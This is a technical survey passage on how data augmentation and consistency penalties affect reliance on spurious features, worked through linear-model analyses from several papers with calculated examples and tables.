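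The negative half of this theorem is weaker than it sounds. Any nonzero weight on a spurious feature produces an infinite loss if the feature can shift without limit. The proof shows only that a finite sample almost never gives a weight of exactly zero, so it applies equally to a chance weight of 0.001 and to the systematic 0.70 in the regression example. CoRe with a finite penalty would generally have an infinite loss under the same shifts.

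Their second theorem relates λ to the size of a shift. The size ξ is the shift's average squared length relative to how much the spurious features vary within groups. The worst loss over all shifts up to size ξ is approximately the ordinary loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. Choosing λ = √ξ therefore prepares the model for shifts up to that size. The approximation assumes that both the shifts and the variation within groups are small.

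Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method for making networks resistant to deliberately misleading inputs, treats an image and its manipulated version as a pair. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that, with squared differences, this method is equivalent to their prediction penalty.

### What the pairs require

To compute a consistency penalty, we have to know which copy belongs to which original. A program that makes the copies can easily record this, but data from other sources often come without pairs. Huang and colleagues give the example of DomainBed, a collection of image sets from different domains, where the same object doesn't appear in each domain.

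Wrong pairs can raise the test error considerably. Suppose that 5% of the copies in the regression example are attached to a randomly chosen original. The two members of such a pair have different core features, so the penalty also shrinks the weight on the core feature. At λ = 10 this weight falls to 0.47, and the test error is 0.53, slightly worse than with no penalty. The best choice is then λ ≈ 1.5, with an error of 0.33. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried two penalties that ignore which images belong together, one on the variance of all predictions and one on the variance within each class. Neither improved the results on pictures where the spurious relation was reversed.

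Correct pairs that differ in too many ways are also less useful. In the glasses experiment, pairing different photographs of the same person reduced the error on the reversed pictures only to 28%, compared with 13% when each photograph was paired with a copy of itself at a different compression level. Two photographs of one person differ in lighting, pose and background as well as in quality. However, different photographs can be used without knowing in advance which feature is spurious, whereas making copies requires deciding what to alter.

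The number of pairs can be small. In a set of 20,000 drawings of adults and children, where the children mostly moved and the adults mostly stood still, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired 50 drawings with another drawing of the same figure. The error on dancing adults and motionless children fell from 41% to 9%. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses few pairs, but computes from them a corrective gradient that supplements the ordinary training step.

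The alteration must not change the core feature, and this matters more as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose that editing the background also disturbs the cow's outline slightly, adding noise with a tenth of the core feature's standard deviation. With λ = 10, this raises the test error only from 0.25 to 0.27. With λ = 100, the error is 0.51, almost as high as without the penalty, because keeping its predictions consistent forces the model to rely much less on the core feature.

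Sometimes it isn't obvious whether a feature is core or spurious. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant. In their experiment on telling elephants from horses, they added grey versions of 250 elephant pictures and penalised disagreement between each picture and its grey version. The error on recoloured animals fell from just over 50% to about 30%, but on ordinary pictures it rose from 24% to 30%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common red-brown elephants are in the pictures the model will be used on.

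With a flexible learner, the kind of alteration matters even when the pairs are perfect. When the copies reverse s, the learner's prediction, s·tanh(xs/σ_ε²), still depends on s but is the same for s and −s. A consistency penalty of any strength is therefore zero on every pair and changes nothing. With random noise, if s can take any value in the copy whatever it was in the original, a sufficiently strong penalty makes even a flexible learner ignore s.

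Computation is less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs twice as much computation as training on one example at a time, since each step processes an original and its copy. Augmented ERM already processes both, and the penalty adds very little to that.

A large λ slows training. For logistic loss, Theorem 4 in Huang and colleagues bounds the size of the gradient after T steps of gradient descent by a quantity that grows linearly with λ and shrinks with √T. In a small classification problem with one core and one spurious feature, the Adam optimiser needed about 81 steps to converge at λ = 0.5, 152 at λ = 100 and 803 at λ = 10,000. Huang and colleagues say that the best λ in their experiments lay between 0.2 and 100, although their table for the coloured digits lists 1,000 for one set-up. They also found that a λ that seemed too large could become the best after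 longer training.

Choosing λ is hard because the wrong predictor fits the training data better. In the table above, the error on the originals rises from 0.053 to 0.248 as the test error falls from 0.524 to 0.250. Tuning λ on held-out data that resemble the originals will therefore set it to zero. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest penalty that doesn't raise the validation loss considerably, but admit that the choice is "somewhat subjective". In the regression example, even that rule would choose too small a penalty, since the right predictor has almost five times the validation error of augmented ERM. It would be better to tune λ on a small validation set in which the spurious relation is absent or reversed, if one can be collected.

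## What changes when data are limited

With unlimited data, the only error in the trained weights is the bias calculated so far. A limited sample adds sampling error, which shrinks as examples accumulate. In some theoretical work on sampling error, augmented ERM converges to the right predictor, which can seem to contradict the permanent bias. As before, figures and derivations without a named source are new.

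### Counting the altered directions

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, study linear regression with d inputs, N originals and one or more copies of each. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus independent noise of variance σ², and every copy keeps its original's label. They compare augmented ERM with an infinitely strong consistency penalty, which forces the model to make the same prediction for an original and its copies. Their excess risk is the average squared distance between the trained model's predictions and those of the true weights, over the originals and copies used in training. Averaged over the label noise, it is

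- (d − d_aug)σ²/N with the consistency constraint
- (d − d_aug + d')σ²/N with augmented ERM

Here d_aug is the number of independent directions in which the copies differ from their originals (the rank of the matrix of differences). If an editor changes only the greenness of the field, d_aug is 1, however many copies she makes. The constraint rules out any weight along these directions, which leaves d − d_aug weights to estimate. Each adds σ²/N to the risk. Augmented ERM still estimates all d weights. The extra term d' lies between 0 and d_aug and measures how much of the possible reduction in risk augmented ERM fails to achieve.

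The size of d' depends on the edit. An original and its copy share label noise, so the noise can affect the weight on an altered input only through that input's average over the two examples. Suppose there is one copy per original, the inputs are uncorrelated in the sample, and the copy multiplies an input by c. That input then contributes (1 + c)²/(2(1 + c²)) to d'. Doubling the input contributes 0.9, erasing it 0.5 and reversing it 0. Augmented ERM with reversed copies therefore does as well as the constraint, so reversal is an exception here too.

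Yang and colleagues simulate a linear regression with 30 inputs, 50 original examples and a noise variance of 1. Only five inputs affect the label. The copies alter some or all of the others, doubling or reversing the sign of each one they alter. Ordinary least squares fitted to the originals would have an excess risk of 30/50 = 0.6 on them. With the constraint, the formula gives 0.2 when the copies alter 20 inputs and 0.1 when they alter 25. For augmented ERM with 25 altered inputs, it gives values from 0.1, if the copies reverse them all, to about 0.54, if they double them all. The simulated risks matched the theorem.

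The bounds the paper derives for networks with one hidden layer also favor the constraint. With one copy per original and all but one direction altered, the bound scales as √(d/N) for augmented ERM and as √(1/N) for the constraint. The advantage should be largest when there are few copies, and a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, is consistent with this. A finite consistency penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1% with one copy per picture, but only from 69.3% to 70.3% with fifteen.

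### Label-invariant and label-preserving copies

Both of these risks go to zero as N grows, whereas the excess test error of 0.27 in Huang and colleagues' example does not. The two results rest on different assumptions about the copies. Yang and colleagues call an augmentation label-invariant if the label has the same distribution given the original as given the copy, P(y | original) = P(y | copy). Huang and colleagues use "invariant" to mean only that the copy keeps its original's label, which is label-preserving augmentation. A copy can be label-preserving without being label-invariant.

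If the farmer sorts his cattle by outline, moving a cow to another field in the picture is label-invariant. If he sorts them by weight, the field carries extra information about the label. When an editor moves a heavy, slim cow from green grass to dry ground and keeps her recorded weight, the label is still correct for that cow. But it is unusual for a picture of that kind, so the augmentation is not label-invariant.

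In Huang and colleagues' example the violation is extreme. The originals have s = y, so an original with s = 3 has a label of 3. When a = 0.5, its copy has s of about 1.5 but keeps the label of 3. In Yang and colleagues' model, the true weights are w_x = 0 and w_s = 1 with no label noise, and almost every copy contradicts these weights, so their first theorem does not apply. Yang and colleagues also measure risk against the true weights of the training distribution, which makes relying on s correct, while Huang and colleagues test the model where s is zero.

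When the augmentation is label-invariant and changes only s, the true weight on s is zero, and the weight estimated by augmented ERM approaches zero as data accumulate. With one core feature, one spurious feature and a noise variance of 0.25, the excess risk is 0.25/N with the constraint and at most 0.5/N with augmented ERM. For 100 original examples, these values are 0.0025 and at most 0.005, so the error is small either way.

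### Copies with slightly wrong labels

A second theorem by Yang and colleagues covers augmented copies that slightly violate label invariance. The penalised model learns labels only from the originals, and its consistency penalty has a finite strength λ. With the best λ, its excess risk goes to zero as N grows. Augmented ERM also fits the labels of the copies, so it keeps some bias however large N is.

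The paper's example again has 30 inputs and 50 originals. Ten inputs affect the label, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the label noise has variance 0.01. The copies add noise of variance 0.1 to the last 24 inputs, four of which affect the label. With unlimited data and one copy per original, augmented ERM would shrink those four weights to about 0.95 and have an excess risk of about 0.009 on the originals, nearly as large as the label-noise variance. In the simulation, the best λ was 3.2, and the penalised model did better than augmented ERM.

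This resembles the permanent bias, but the remedy is the opposite. Any fixed penalty would shrink the four weights too, so the best λ must fall towards zero as N grows. In the limit, the penalised regression becomes ordinary least squares on the originals alone. That is right if the test cases resemble the originals. In Huang and colleagues' example, however, it would put all the weight on s and give a test error of 1.25. The best λ for their test cases is infinite. The theorem therefore does not show that a well-tuned penalty removes a spurious feature.

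### Sampling error and permanent bias together

Both errors appear in one calculation if Huang and colleagues' single core feature becomes d uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance, whose weighted sum has variance 1. The other values stay as before (σ_ε² = 0.25, σ_n² = 0.1, a = 0.5 and one copy per original). When N is larger than d and both are large, augmented ERM gives s a weight of about

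w_s = f·m·σ_ε² / (D/4 + f·(m²σ_ε² + σ_n²/4)), with f = 1 − d/N.

As before, m = (1 + a)/2 is the average multiple of the label in s, and D is the average squared difference between s in an original and s in its copy. The factor f appears because, in a finite sample, d core inputs can fit a share d/N of the label noise by chance, leaving only the rest for s to help predict.

| Originals per core input (N/d) | w_s, augmented ERM | Excess test error, augmented ERM | Excess test error, consistency constraint |
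|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.0025 |
| unlimited | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0 |

More data makes augmented ERM rely more on the spurious feature. The excess test error of augmented ERM is lowest at around three originals per core input, then rises slightly because bias grows by more than sampling error shrinks. Under the constraint, the excess error is entirely sampling error and keeps falling as data are added.

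With fewer than about two originals per core input, augmented ERM has lower error than the constrained method. The weight on s accounts for part of the prediction and so shrinks the core weights, which are mostly noise in a small sample. A developer who compares the two methods on a small dataset could therefore conclude that the constraint increases error, and reach the opposite conclusion with ten times as many examples.

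### More weights than examples

If N is at most d, a linear model can fit every original and every copy exactly, including the label noise. An exact fit forces w_s to zero, so augmented ERM and the constraint give the same predictor, without the permanent bias. But the training data no longer determine all the core weights.

A model with more weights than examples is called overparametrised. Many sets of weights fit its training data perfectly, and theorists usually study the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solution. This solution has zero weight in every direction that the training examples don't cover. Adding correct examples can then increase the test error, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

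The simplest case in the analysis has three inputs, no label noise and a single training example, which is nonzero only in the third input. Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0. The minimum-norm solution sets both to 0, so the second is correct by luck. Suppose a second example is then added, with the first two inputs equal to 1, the third equal to 0, and the correct label, 1. The minimum-norm solution now sets both weights to ½, which moves the first closer to its true value and the second further away. The test error rises if the variance of the second input is more than three times that of the first.

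Every label in this example is correct under the true weights, so the augmentation is label-invariant. The harm comes from the minimum-norm rule, which splits the new information equally between the two inputs, although equal errors in their weights do not raise the test error equally. Raghunathan and colleagues list conditions that rule out this harm. One is that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Another is that the originals and copies together cover every direction, which enough varied data will achieve. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, training on adversarially altered pictures increased the error on ordinary pictures, but by less as the training set grew.

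Augmentation doesn't always do harm when data are limited. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020), which also studies an overparametrised linear model, finds that label-invariant transformations can reduce the estimation error in proportion to the information they add.

Raghunathan and colleagues also analyse a remedy, robust self-training. A model trained on the original data first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then learns to match those predictions while giving the same output for each input and its altered versions. For linear regression with no label noise, unlimited unlabelled inputs and alterations that preserve the correct label, they prove that the second model's error on ordinary inputs is no higher than the first model's, and that altering the inputs does not increase the second model's error.

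### When removing the feature costs accuracy

A strong consistency penalty has nearly the same effect as deleting the spurious feature, and in an overparametrised model deletion can itself reduce accuracy. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study the case where the label and the spurious feature are both exact weighted sums of the core features, so the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core features provide.

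In the paper's smallest example, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + c·z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the label is 2. Without s, the minimum-norm solution predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With s, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, because this reduces the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + c·z₂. This is correct for c = 2 and better than the prediction without s for any c between 0 and 4. For c = −2, removing s reduces the error.

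Whether removal helps thus depends on how the spurious feature relates to the label in directions the training data do not cover. Khani and Liang's exact condition involves the true weights and the core features in both training and test data, so different groups in the same population can gain or lose from the same removal. Balancing the dataset so that s and the label are unrelated does not determine whether removal helps. Unless the labels are proportional to s, the same labels and values of s are compatible with some core features for which removal helps and others for which it hurts.

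With several spurious features, removing one can increase reliance on the others. In another of the paper's examples, the label is twice the sum of three core features, and two spurious features both equal 1 in the only training example. The minimum-norm solution gives each spurious feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

These losses disappear when the training examples cover every direction, because the core features then determine the label exactly. When coverage is incomplete, Khani and Liang use robust self-training to produce a final model that doesn't use s but keeps the accuracy of the model that had access to it.

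### Ridge strength and model size

In Bombari and Mondelli's model, where spurious features are only correlated with the core ones, the ridge penalty causes reliance on the spurious features. As the penalty gets stronger, their measure of reliance first rises and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. For example, with unlimited data, let one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them and a true core weight of 1. The spurious weight is then 0 without a penalty, peaks at 0.25 at a ridge strength of 0.6, and falls to 0.07 at a strength of 10.

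When examples are few, a given ridge strength λ acts like a stronger one. Bombari and Mondelli's formula for reliance on the spurious feature contains an effective strength τ, which is always larger than λ. With twice as many examples as inputs, τ can be up to twice λ.

They also prove that tuning the penalty λ on ordinary held-out data leaves some reliance on the spurious features if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances and there are enough examples per input. Under these conditions, the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. The spurious features help predict the label on ordinary data because they are correlated with the core features.

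Large models can behave as if they had a ridge penalty even when nobody has added one. Bombari and Mondelli study random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed layer of random nonlinear units and train only the final weights. When there are far more units than examples, such a model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty of

(inputs / examples) × (nonlinearity of the units) + a multiple of (inputs / units) × λ.

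The first term remains when λ is zero. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and tanh units, a common type, its estimated value was about 0.05, enough to produce clear reliance on the spurious features. With almost linear units, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero. Once the model is very wide, adding more units does not change the first term, but doubling the number of examples halves it. This reliance therefore comes from limited data, unlike the permanent bias.

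None of these results gives the test error of augmented training in a limited sample when the spurious feature also changes at test time. The most general theorem on augmentation and test error, in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, allows edits that depend on the label, so it can cover copies with s = a·y + n. But it assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the originals, so it does not cover a shift. A companion result, which does not depend on the test cases, approximates any fixed combination of the trained weights if there is some ridge penalty, so it could predict the weight on a spurious feature. This would also be enough to calculate the error under a shift when there are only a few inputs. With many inputs, the calculation would also require approximating a quadratic expression in the weights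 that involves the covariance of the shifted test data, and the paper proves such an approximation only for the training covariance.

In the paper's simulations, augmentation reduced the variance of the predictions and added little bias over a wide range of settings. But this bias was measured on data like the original data, where predictions that use a spurious feature can be correct. The error could still be large after the data distribution shifts.

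## Other linear models: few domains, hidden causes and incomplete edits

In Huang and colleagues' example, the spurious feature contains the label itself. In other linear analyses, the correlation arises because the training data come from too few places, a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the label, or certain words happen to go with certain answers. The origin of the correlation affects which alterations work and whether the original examples can stay in the training set. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

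### Too few domains

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, study data that come from separate domains, such as photographs from different wildlife cameras. The background varies between cameras, but part of it helps predict the species on any camera. For example, an elephant is more likely in a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. Whether there are two trees or three is unrelated to the species, but when the data come from few cameras, the number of trees can correlate with particular species by chance.

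In the paper's model, each domain has useful and spurious attributes, all drawn independently with variance τ². The label depends on the useful attributes and on features that don't vary between domains. Each example gives the learner only a noisy reading of each attribute, with noise variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures the variation between domains relative to the variation within them, and Gao and colleagues assume that it exceeds 1.

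The spurious attributes are independent of the label over all possible domains, but not in a sample of D domains, because each set of useful attributes comes with one particular set of spurious ones. More examples from the same domains don't remove this dependence.

Suppose each domain is a farm, where the climate affects the weight of the cattle but the camera's colour tint does not. The training data come from one farm, whose climate and tint are both 1 above the average for all farms. Both attributes have variance 1 across farms, and readings from individual pictures vary around the farm's values with variance 0.1, so γ² is 10. The table gives the weights for predicting the effect of climate, which is truly 1 per unit of climate, and the error on new farms.

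| Training data | Weight on climate | Weight on tint | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| tint redrawn at random, originals discarded | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| equal shares of originals and redrawn copies | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| climate and tint both redrawn, originals discarded | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without augmentation, least squares splits the weight equally between climate and tint, since they are equally good predictors on this one farm. Gao and colleagues train on the transformed data alone, so their method corresponds to the second row. Keeping the originals would leave a small weight on the tint because, as explained earlier, the pooled covariance between the spurious feature and the unexplained part of the label isn't zero.

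The general result concerns excess risk, the error on new domains above that of the best linear predictor. Let p be the total number of domain features, useful and spurious together, and let β be the true weights on the useful attributes. Theorem 1 applies when D is smaller than p. Even with unlimited data per domain, the average excess risk without augmentation is at least

F·(1 − D/p), with F = τ²γ²‖β‖²/(1 + γ²).

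The proof uses the fact that D domains can differ from the average in at most D of the p directions. Along the others, the training data contain only measurement noise, so least squares gives them no weight. Because the sampled directions are random, on average a share 1 − D/p of the squared length of β lies outside them. With γ² = 10 and D far below p, the remaining terms are tiny and the bound is almost exact.

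Generic augmentations, such as flipping or cropping a picture, have the same lower bound (Corollary 1). In this model, they redraw features that are unrelated to both the label and the domain. With unlimited data, least squares already gives these features a weight of zero, so redrawing them leaves the predictor unchanged.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, targeted augmentation, redraws the spurious domain features from a distribution with the same overall variance and leaves the useful ones unchanged. The redrawn features are independent of everything else in the training data, so their weights are exactly zero, and only the weights on the useful features remain to be estimated. Theorem 2 bounds the excess risk by a quantity of order log D / D, which depends on the number of useful features and no longer on p.

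Redrawing all the domain features sets the useful weights to zero as well. For example, pasting elephants onto every kind of background stops the model from using the habitat as well as the accidental trees. By Theorem 4, the excess risk is then F, no matter how many domains the training data cover. The exact expressions in the paper's proofs also imply that if γ² exceeds 1 and data per domain are unlimited, redrawing all the domain features is never better than no augmentation.

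Gao and colleagues simulated the model using ridge regression, with γ² = 10, 5 useful domain features and 500 spurious ones. With 100,000 examples in total, the error without augmentation was high when D was small and fell slowly as domains were added. Generic augmentation did not reduce the error, while targeted augmentation reduced it substantially. When all the domain features were redrawn, the error was high and stayed constant as domains were added.

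With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation helped because it stopped the model from using irrelevant features to memorise individual examples. With fewer than 1,000 domains, though, its error was still clearly higher than targeted augmentation's. Redrawing everything also beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there were few domains, so the stronger conclusion above depends on having plenty of data.

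The paper guarantees that targeted augmentation beats no augmentation (Theorem 3), but over a much narrower range than the advantage seen in simulation. For the simulated values, the guarantee covers only 240 to 311 domains. At 250 domains, the excess risk is at least 50% of F without augmentation and at most about 3% of F with it. The simulation also showed a large gap outside the guaranteed range.

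This kind of reliance on spurious features is less persistent than in Huang and colleagues' example. It decreases as training covers more domains, much as sampling error decreases with more examples in Yang and colleagues' analysis. It remains only if all the new data come from the old domains.

### Hidden causes

In the earlier example, rain affects both the fields and the cattle, so unrecorded rainfall is a hidden cause, or confounder. A regression attributes part of the rain's effect to the recorded inputs, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct this. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* examines how far augmentation can reduce confounding bias.

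In the linear version, the label is f·X + ξ, where X is the vector of inputs, f contains their true causal weights, and the residual ξ includes the direct effect of the hidden cause. Ordinary regression is biased because ξ is correlated with X. The model also allows the label to influence the inputs, as in Huang and colleagues' example.

The augmentation adds random noise to the inputs only along directions in which f is zero, so it doesn't change the true effect of the inputs on the label. Training uses only the noised data. The noised inputs and their labels have the same joint distribution as if the noise had been added before the label was generated. The paper therefore describes the augmentation as a soft intervention, meaning a change in how the inputs are generated that need not remove all of the hidden cause's influence on them.

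The paper measures confounding bias as the squared difference between the trained predictor and f·X, averaged over the original input distribution. By Theorem 3, augmentation never increases this quantity. The noise acts as a ridge penalty along the noised directions, pulling the weights there toward zero, which is their true value.

The theorem also says that augmentation leaves the bias unchanged if the noise directions are orthogonal to the direction in which the inputs covary with the residual. Under the ordinary definition of orthogonality, this condition is exact for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In general, the bias stays the same exactly when ordinary least squares already gives the noised directions no weight. Augmentation therefore has to add noise to the spurious features to help.

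Even then, the bias usually remains. Suppose rainfall C has variance 1 and affects a cow's outline, x = C + noise, the greenness of her field, s = C + noise, and her weight, y = x + C + noise. The noise terms in x and s each have variance 1. The true causal weights are 1 for the outline and 0 for greenness. Adding noise to s and discarding the originals gives the following results.

| Variance of the noise added to s | w_x | w_s | Confounding bias (the paper's measure) | Squared error of the weights |
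|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 1.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| unlimited | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The spurious weight falls towards zero, but the core weight moves further from its causal value. Greenness was a partial proxy for the unrecorded rain, so without it the outline's weight includes more of the rain's effect. Whether this is harmful depends on how the model is used later. If only the link between rain and greenness breaks, 1.5 is the best weight for predicting from the outline alone. If a farmer wants to know how much heavier a cow gets when he enlarges her outline by means other than rain, the correct weight is 1, and the augmented model overstates it more than the original model did.

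Huang and colleagues' example is more favourable because nothing confounds the core feature. If the model is trained only on copies that keep the full correlation (a = 1) and have noise of variance 0.1, the spurious weight is 0.71. Increasing the noise variance to 10 reduces the spurious weight to 0.02 and raises the core weight to 0.98, close to its true value of 1.

### Using the added noise as an instrument

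The paper's second method also uses the record of which noise the augmentation added to each example. It borrows from instrumental-variable regression, a standard way to estimate an effect despite a hidden cause. An instrument is something that changes the input, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the input. For example, a farmer could randomly choose which cows get extra feed. If feed affects a cow's weight only through her outline, comparing the two groups shows the effect of the outline, regardless of rainfall.

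The added noise meets these three requirements, but it has no effect on the label at all. The average label is the same for every value of the noise, so the instrument shows only that the weights along the noised directions should be zero. Infinitely many predictors satisfy this. To choose among them, the paper minimises

instrumental-variable error + α × ordinary squared error,

with both terms computed on the noised data. It calls this IV-like regression. Corollary 2 states that, for any finite α, it never has a larger confounding bias than plain augmentation, and that the bias is smaller except in the case where augmentation has no effect.

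In the linear model, the part of the prediction that varies with the noise is the weight vector multiplied by the noise. Its variance is the same ridge penalty as before, so the extra term strengthens that penalty. The method therefore gives the same weights as plain augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. In the rain example, noise of variance 1 and α = 0.1 give the weights in the row for variance 11. The method is also equivalent to adding a prediction-level consistency penalty of strength 1/α between each original and its noised copy.

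Like that penalty, the method therefore does not need strongly distorted inputs, but it removes no bias that stronger noise would leave. Augmentation adds no noise along the directions in which f is not zero, and the hidden cause can still distort the weights there.

The paper's simulation uses 32 inputs and 2,048 samples, with the true weights and the effects of the hidden cause drawn at random. The noise covers all 31 directions orthogonal to f. Choosing these directions requires knowing everything about f except its length and sign. The paper acknowledges that nobody would know this in practice. The test is favourable because, with enough noise, little remains to be estimated except the overall strength of the effect.

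As the hidden cause grew stronger, the error of ordinary regression rose. Plain augmentation reduced the error, and IV-like regression reduced it further. Instrumental-variable regression without the ordinary error term was unstable and generally did poorly. With a finite sample, intermediate values of α worked best, although in theory smaller values are always at least as good. IV-like regression had little advantage over plain augmentation when the noise was very weak or very strong. It is equivalent to augmenting with stronger noise, which changes little when the noise is already very strong.

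The simulation measures the squared error of the weights instead of the quantity in Theorem 3. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this error will fall, and in the rain example the error rises once the noise is strong. The simulated improvement therefore provides evidence beyond a check of the theorem.

Someone still has to know which changes leave the outcome unaffected. The paper suggests applying every such augmentation available, in the hope that some reach the spurious directions. α also has to be chosen without data from the changed conditions, and the paper uses cross-validation, among other methods. Cross-validation worked well in the simulation, but the paper describes it as less principled because the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data.

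### Edits that change the label

The copies discussed so far keep their label while the spurious feature changes. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses the opposite approach for text, in which the label changes and the spurious feature stays the same. An editor turns a positive film review into a negative one, changing only what is necessary, so a review of a horror film still contains the word "horror" but now has the opposite label. The model is trained on the originals together with these edited examples, which are called revisions here to distinguish them from copies.

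Kaushik and colleagues use two linear models to explain when a regression relies on the wrong words. In the causal model, a hidden variable affects both a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label. Ordinary least squares then gives x₂ a weight of zero. If x₁ is measured with noise, x₂ gives extra information about the true value of x₁ and gets a nonzero weight. When every coefficient and every variance is 1, including the measurement noise's variance, the weights are 0.6 on x₁ and 0.2 on x₂. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has an effect similar to measurement noise.

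In the anticausal model, the label produces x₁, as when a reviewer's opinion influences their choice of words. Another trait of the review, correlated with the label, produces x₂. Here x₂ gets some weight even without measurement noise, because x₁ doesn't determine the label exactly. With every coefficient and variance again equal to 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.625 and 0.125.

Kaushik and colleagues interpret the revisions as interventions on the causal feature in one model and on the label in the other. Either intervention would break the link between x₂ and the label, so the trained model should ignore x₂. They offer this as an analogy and prove no theorem about the combined set of originals and revisions.

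The earlier result on reversed copies supplies part of the missing argument. Suppose a revision reverses the sign of the core feature and of the label but keeps s. Its squared error is

(−w_x·x + w_s·s + y)² = (w_x·x − w_s·s − y)²,

which is the error on a copy that keeps x and y and reverses s. A full revision is therefore equivalent to a reversed copy for a linear predictor without a constant term. In equal shares with the originals, it brings the spurious weight to exactly zero. Like reversed copies, revisions need the originals in the pool.

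Editors may find this kind of reversal easier than reversing a spurious feature directly, because they don't have to identify the spurious features or know how these relate to the label. They do have to find all the core features and leave the spurious ones unchanged.

### Incomplete edits

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that revised examples were no more useful for this task than a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on which words the editors change.

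In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman's two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis false, as would changing "two" to "three". If editors change only the verbs, every number word appears equally often with both labels, and a simple classifier learns to ignore numbers.

In Joshi and He's linear model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core and spurious features are Gaussian with means y·μ_r and y·μ_s and variance 1, and both μ_r and μ_s have length 1. Least squares on the original examples gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, so the model uses the core and spurious features equally. The best weights that ignore the spurious features are μ_r/2 and 0.

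The ideal revision reverses the label and moves the core features by twice their mean, to values typical of the other label. With equal numbers of originals and revisions, least squares then gives exactly the best weights. Smaller edits come close to those weights. If editors move the core features only three quarters of that distance, the spurious features get a total weight of about −0.06, compared with 0.33 without revisions.

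Edits that miss some core features do more damage. Suppose editors change one group of core features and leave another group alone. The unedited core features then have the same values under both labels in every pair, just like the spurious features, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. Adding more originals to the pool would restore weight to the unedited core features, but also to the spurious ones, because the training data offer no way to tell the two apart.

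Whether incomplete revisions are worse than none depends on how much of the useful information the editors cover. Let q be the squared length of the edited part of μ_r, so that q = 1 means complete edits. Joshi and He test on data where the spurious features are independent of the label. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete revisions do worse than no revisions if q is below about 0.767. The proof omits a covariance between the edited and unedited core features, which are correlated because both depend on the label. Including it gives an excess test error of

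(1 − q)/(2(1 + q)),

compared with 1/6 for training on the originals alone. The threshold is therefore ½. Classification accuracy has the same threshold, as the table shows.

| Share of core information edited (q) | Excess test error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no revisions | 0.17 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |

The correction makes the result less discouraging but doesn't change its main point, which is that editors who cover less than half of the relevant information do more harm than good on this test.

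The revisions help more when the spurious relation is fully reversed at test time. The model trained on the originals alone is then only 50% accurate, because its core and spurious evidence cancel on average. A model trained on incomplete revisions ignores the spurious features, so its accuracy stays at the value in the table, which is above 50% even for q = 0.25. Incomplete edits lose useful information but protect against changes in the spurious relation, so their net benefit depends on how strongly that relation changes.

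Joshi and He suggest collecting more varied edits or penalising reliance on the edited features. Under their model, repetitive edits can also strengthen a shortcut. If editors make statements false only by inserting "not", negation, a weak shortcut in the originals, becomes the sole basis for the prediction.

### How the linear analyses compare

Results about augmentation can look contradictory when they concern different training sets. In Gao and colleagues' model, redrawing the spurious feature independently gives it a weight of exactly zero because training discards the original examples. Complete revisions also bring the weight to zero, even with the originals included, because they reverse the spurious relation. Huang and colleagues' usual copies neither replace the originals nor reverse the relation. The table covers the linear analyses that include a spurious feature, some of which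 use no altered examples.

| Analysis | Source of the correlation | Are originals kept? | Does the spurious weight reach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
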